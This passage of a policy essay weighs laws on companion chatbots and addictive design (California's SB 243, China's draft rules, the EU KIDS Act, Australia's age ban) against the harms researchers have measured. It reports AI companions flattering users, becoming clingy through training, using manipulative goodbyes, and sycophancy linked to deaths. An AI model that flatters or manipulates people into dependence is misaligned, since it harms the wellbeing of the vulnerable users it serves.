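California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to remind all users, including adults,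 at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

These laws do little about attachment. Both allow a companion to flatter its user every night. Reminding users that a companion is software may not change much, since people who already know this still grieve for it.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that went further. They would require companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and have a person take over when a user talks of suicide. They would also bar companies from making dependence, or the replacement of human contact, a design goal. This ban addresses emotional dependence directly, but a design goal is hard to prove when training makes a chatbot clingy without anyone intending it.

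Europe's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would restrict AI companions for minors, but press accounts differ on how strictly. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would switch off AI chatbots for minors. In Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes a narrower restriction under which chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

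### Minimum ages

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Its online safety regulator reported in August that teenagers were finding relatively easy ways around the ban, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) includes a remark predicting the same for Meta's new limits. Judging the ban requires knowing whether the teenagers who did lose their accounts slept better or lost touch with their friends, and evidence of workarounds doesn't show that.

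Like the Digital Fairness Act, the KIDS Act is only a proposal. It would ban social media accounts for children under 13. Those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts, accessible only through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day. According to LaCasse, the largest platforms would have to prove that their products are safe for minors and free of endless scrolling, profiling-based feeds and notifications during sleeping hours.

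### Have researchers measured the harms these rules target?

| Rule | Harm it targets | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act cases on addictive design; Digital Fairness Act | Compulsive or excessive use | Self-control problems caused about 31% of adults' use of six apps in 2020. The separate share due to autoplay or scrolling is unknown |
| Digital Services Act case on rabbit holes | Repeated exposure to distressing videos | Feeds narrow quickly for automated accounts. The effect on people's mood over months is unknown |
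| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Distorted decisions that cause significant harm | Manipulative goodbyes delay people briefly. Lasting harm is unmeasured |
| Meta settlement, New Mexico ruling, Australia's minimum age | Damage to young people's mental health | Mostly correlations. Experiments on adults find small effects |
| SB 243 and New York's law | Suicide and self-harm; in California, also overlong chats by minors | Individual cases, but no reliable rate |
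| China's draft; KIDS Act rules on chatbots | Emotional dependence | Some growing attachment in adults within a month. No trials on children |

Lawmakers may have good reason to act anyway. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions, but it might be too late by the time that evidence exists. It also finds that the effectiveness of existing governance tools is rarely measured. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, but one of its examples suggests why rules about design might address harms that rules about content miss. The report links sycophancy to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Because sycophancy is a pattern across many replies, a moderator reading them one by one might find nothing to remove.

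The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that harm comes from several features acting together on a vulnerable person over months, so rules that check single systems against fixed thresholds can't address it. It adds that platforms withhold the data that could settle the matter while citing the inconclusive published research in court.

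Regulating design also means officials don't have to decide which sad videos a teenager may watch. But design and content are hard to separate fully. Endless scroll keeps Sam up only if the posts hold Sam's interest, and an order to make a recommender "less engagement-oriented" changes which posts people see.

The Centre also argues that regulators who wait to see a change in the average user will always act too late. A small average effect can indeed hide serious harm to a few people, but that reasoning alone would justify almost any rule, including useless ones. Regulators could act early and still measure a change's effects by having platforms introduce it in stages, for example by turning off autoplay for a random half of users three months before the rest. Instagram has enough users for such a trial to detect even very small effects.

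### Do the rules restrict the autonomy they are meant to protect?

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, call for tougher rules because addictive design can systematically undermine users' autonomy. One objection is that rules also restrict people's choices. Someone who likes autoplay, or whose only sympathetic listener is a chatbot, may not feel freer under them.

This objection is weak against a change of default. If autoplay is off by default, Sam can still turn it on himself, rather than having the company choose it for him. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of respondents to the EU's consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, though people who answer consultations are not a random sample.

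Compulsory caps and bans also restrict people who are content with their current use. In the 2020 experiment, 42% of adults said they already used their phones the right amount. The limits in New Mexico, Australia and the KIDS Act apply only to minors, whose parents and schools restrict them in many other ways. Even so, a 14-year-old who can reach an account only through a parent's loses some privacy, which could matter a great deal if she goes online to find people like herself.

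The best argument for a collective restriction is the product market trap, because no student acting alone can choose a campus without TikTok. In the study of American students, most TikTok users would have paid for a month off the app together with other students, but only a third preferred a world without it, so a permanent ban would override the preferences of most users in the study.

Age limits also affect adults, because a platform can't tell who is a child without checking everybody. Lawfare argues that the age checks in Meta's settlement threaten online anonymity, which American courts have long protected. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe warns that the KIDS Act would create a store of identity data attractive to criminals. CCIA's members have an interest in saying so, but the European Consumer Organisation, which usually opposes them, also raises privacy concerns about age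 verification.

A rule requiring platforms to honour the limits users set in advance would avoid most of these problems. It needs no age check, and each user chooses the standard. A good trial also supports it, at least for adults. The Digital Fairness Act's off switch comes fairly close to such a rule, provided that Sam can't turn autoplay back on the moment he wants another video.
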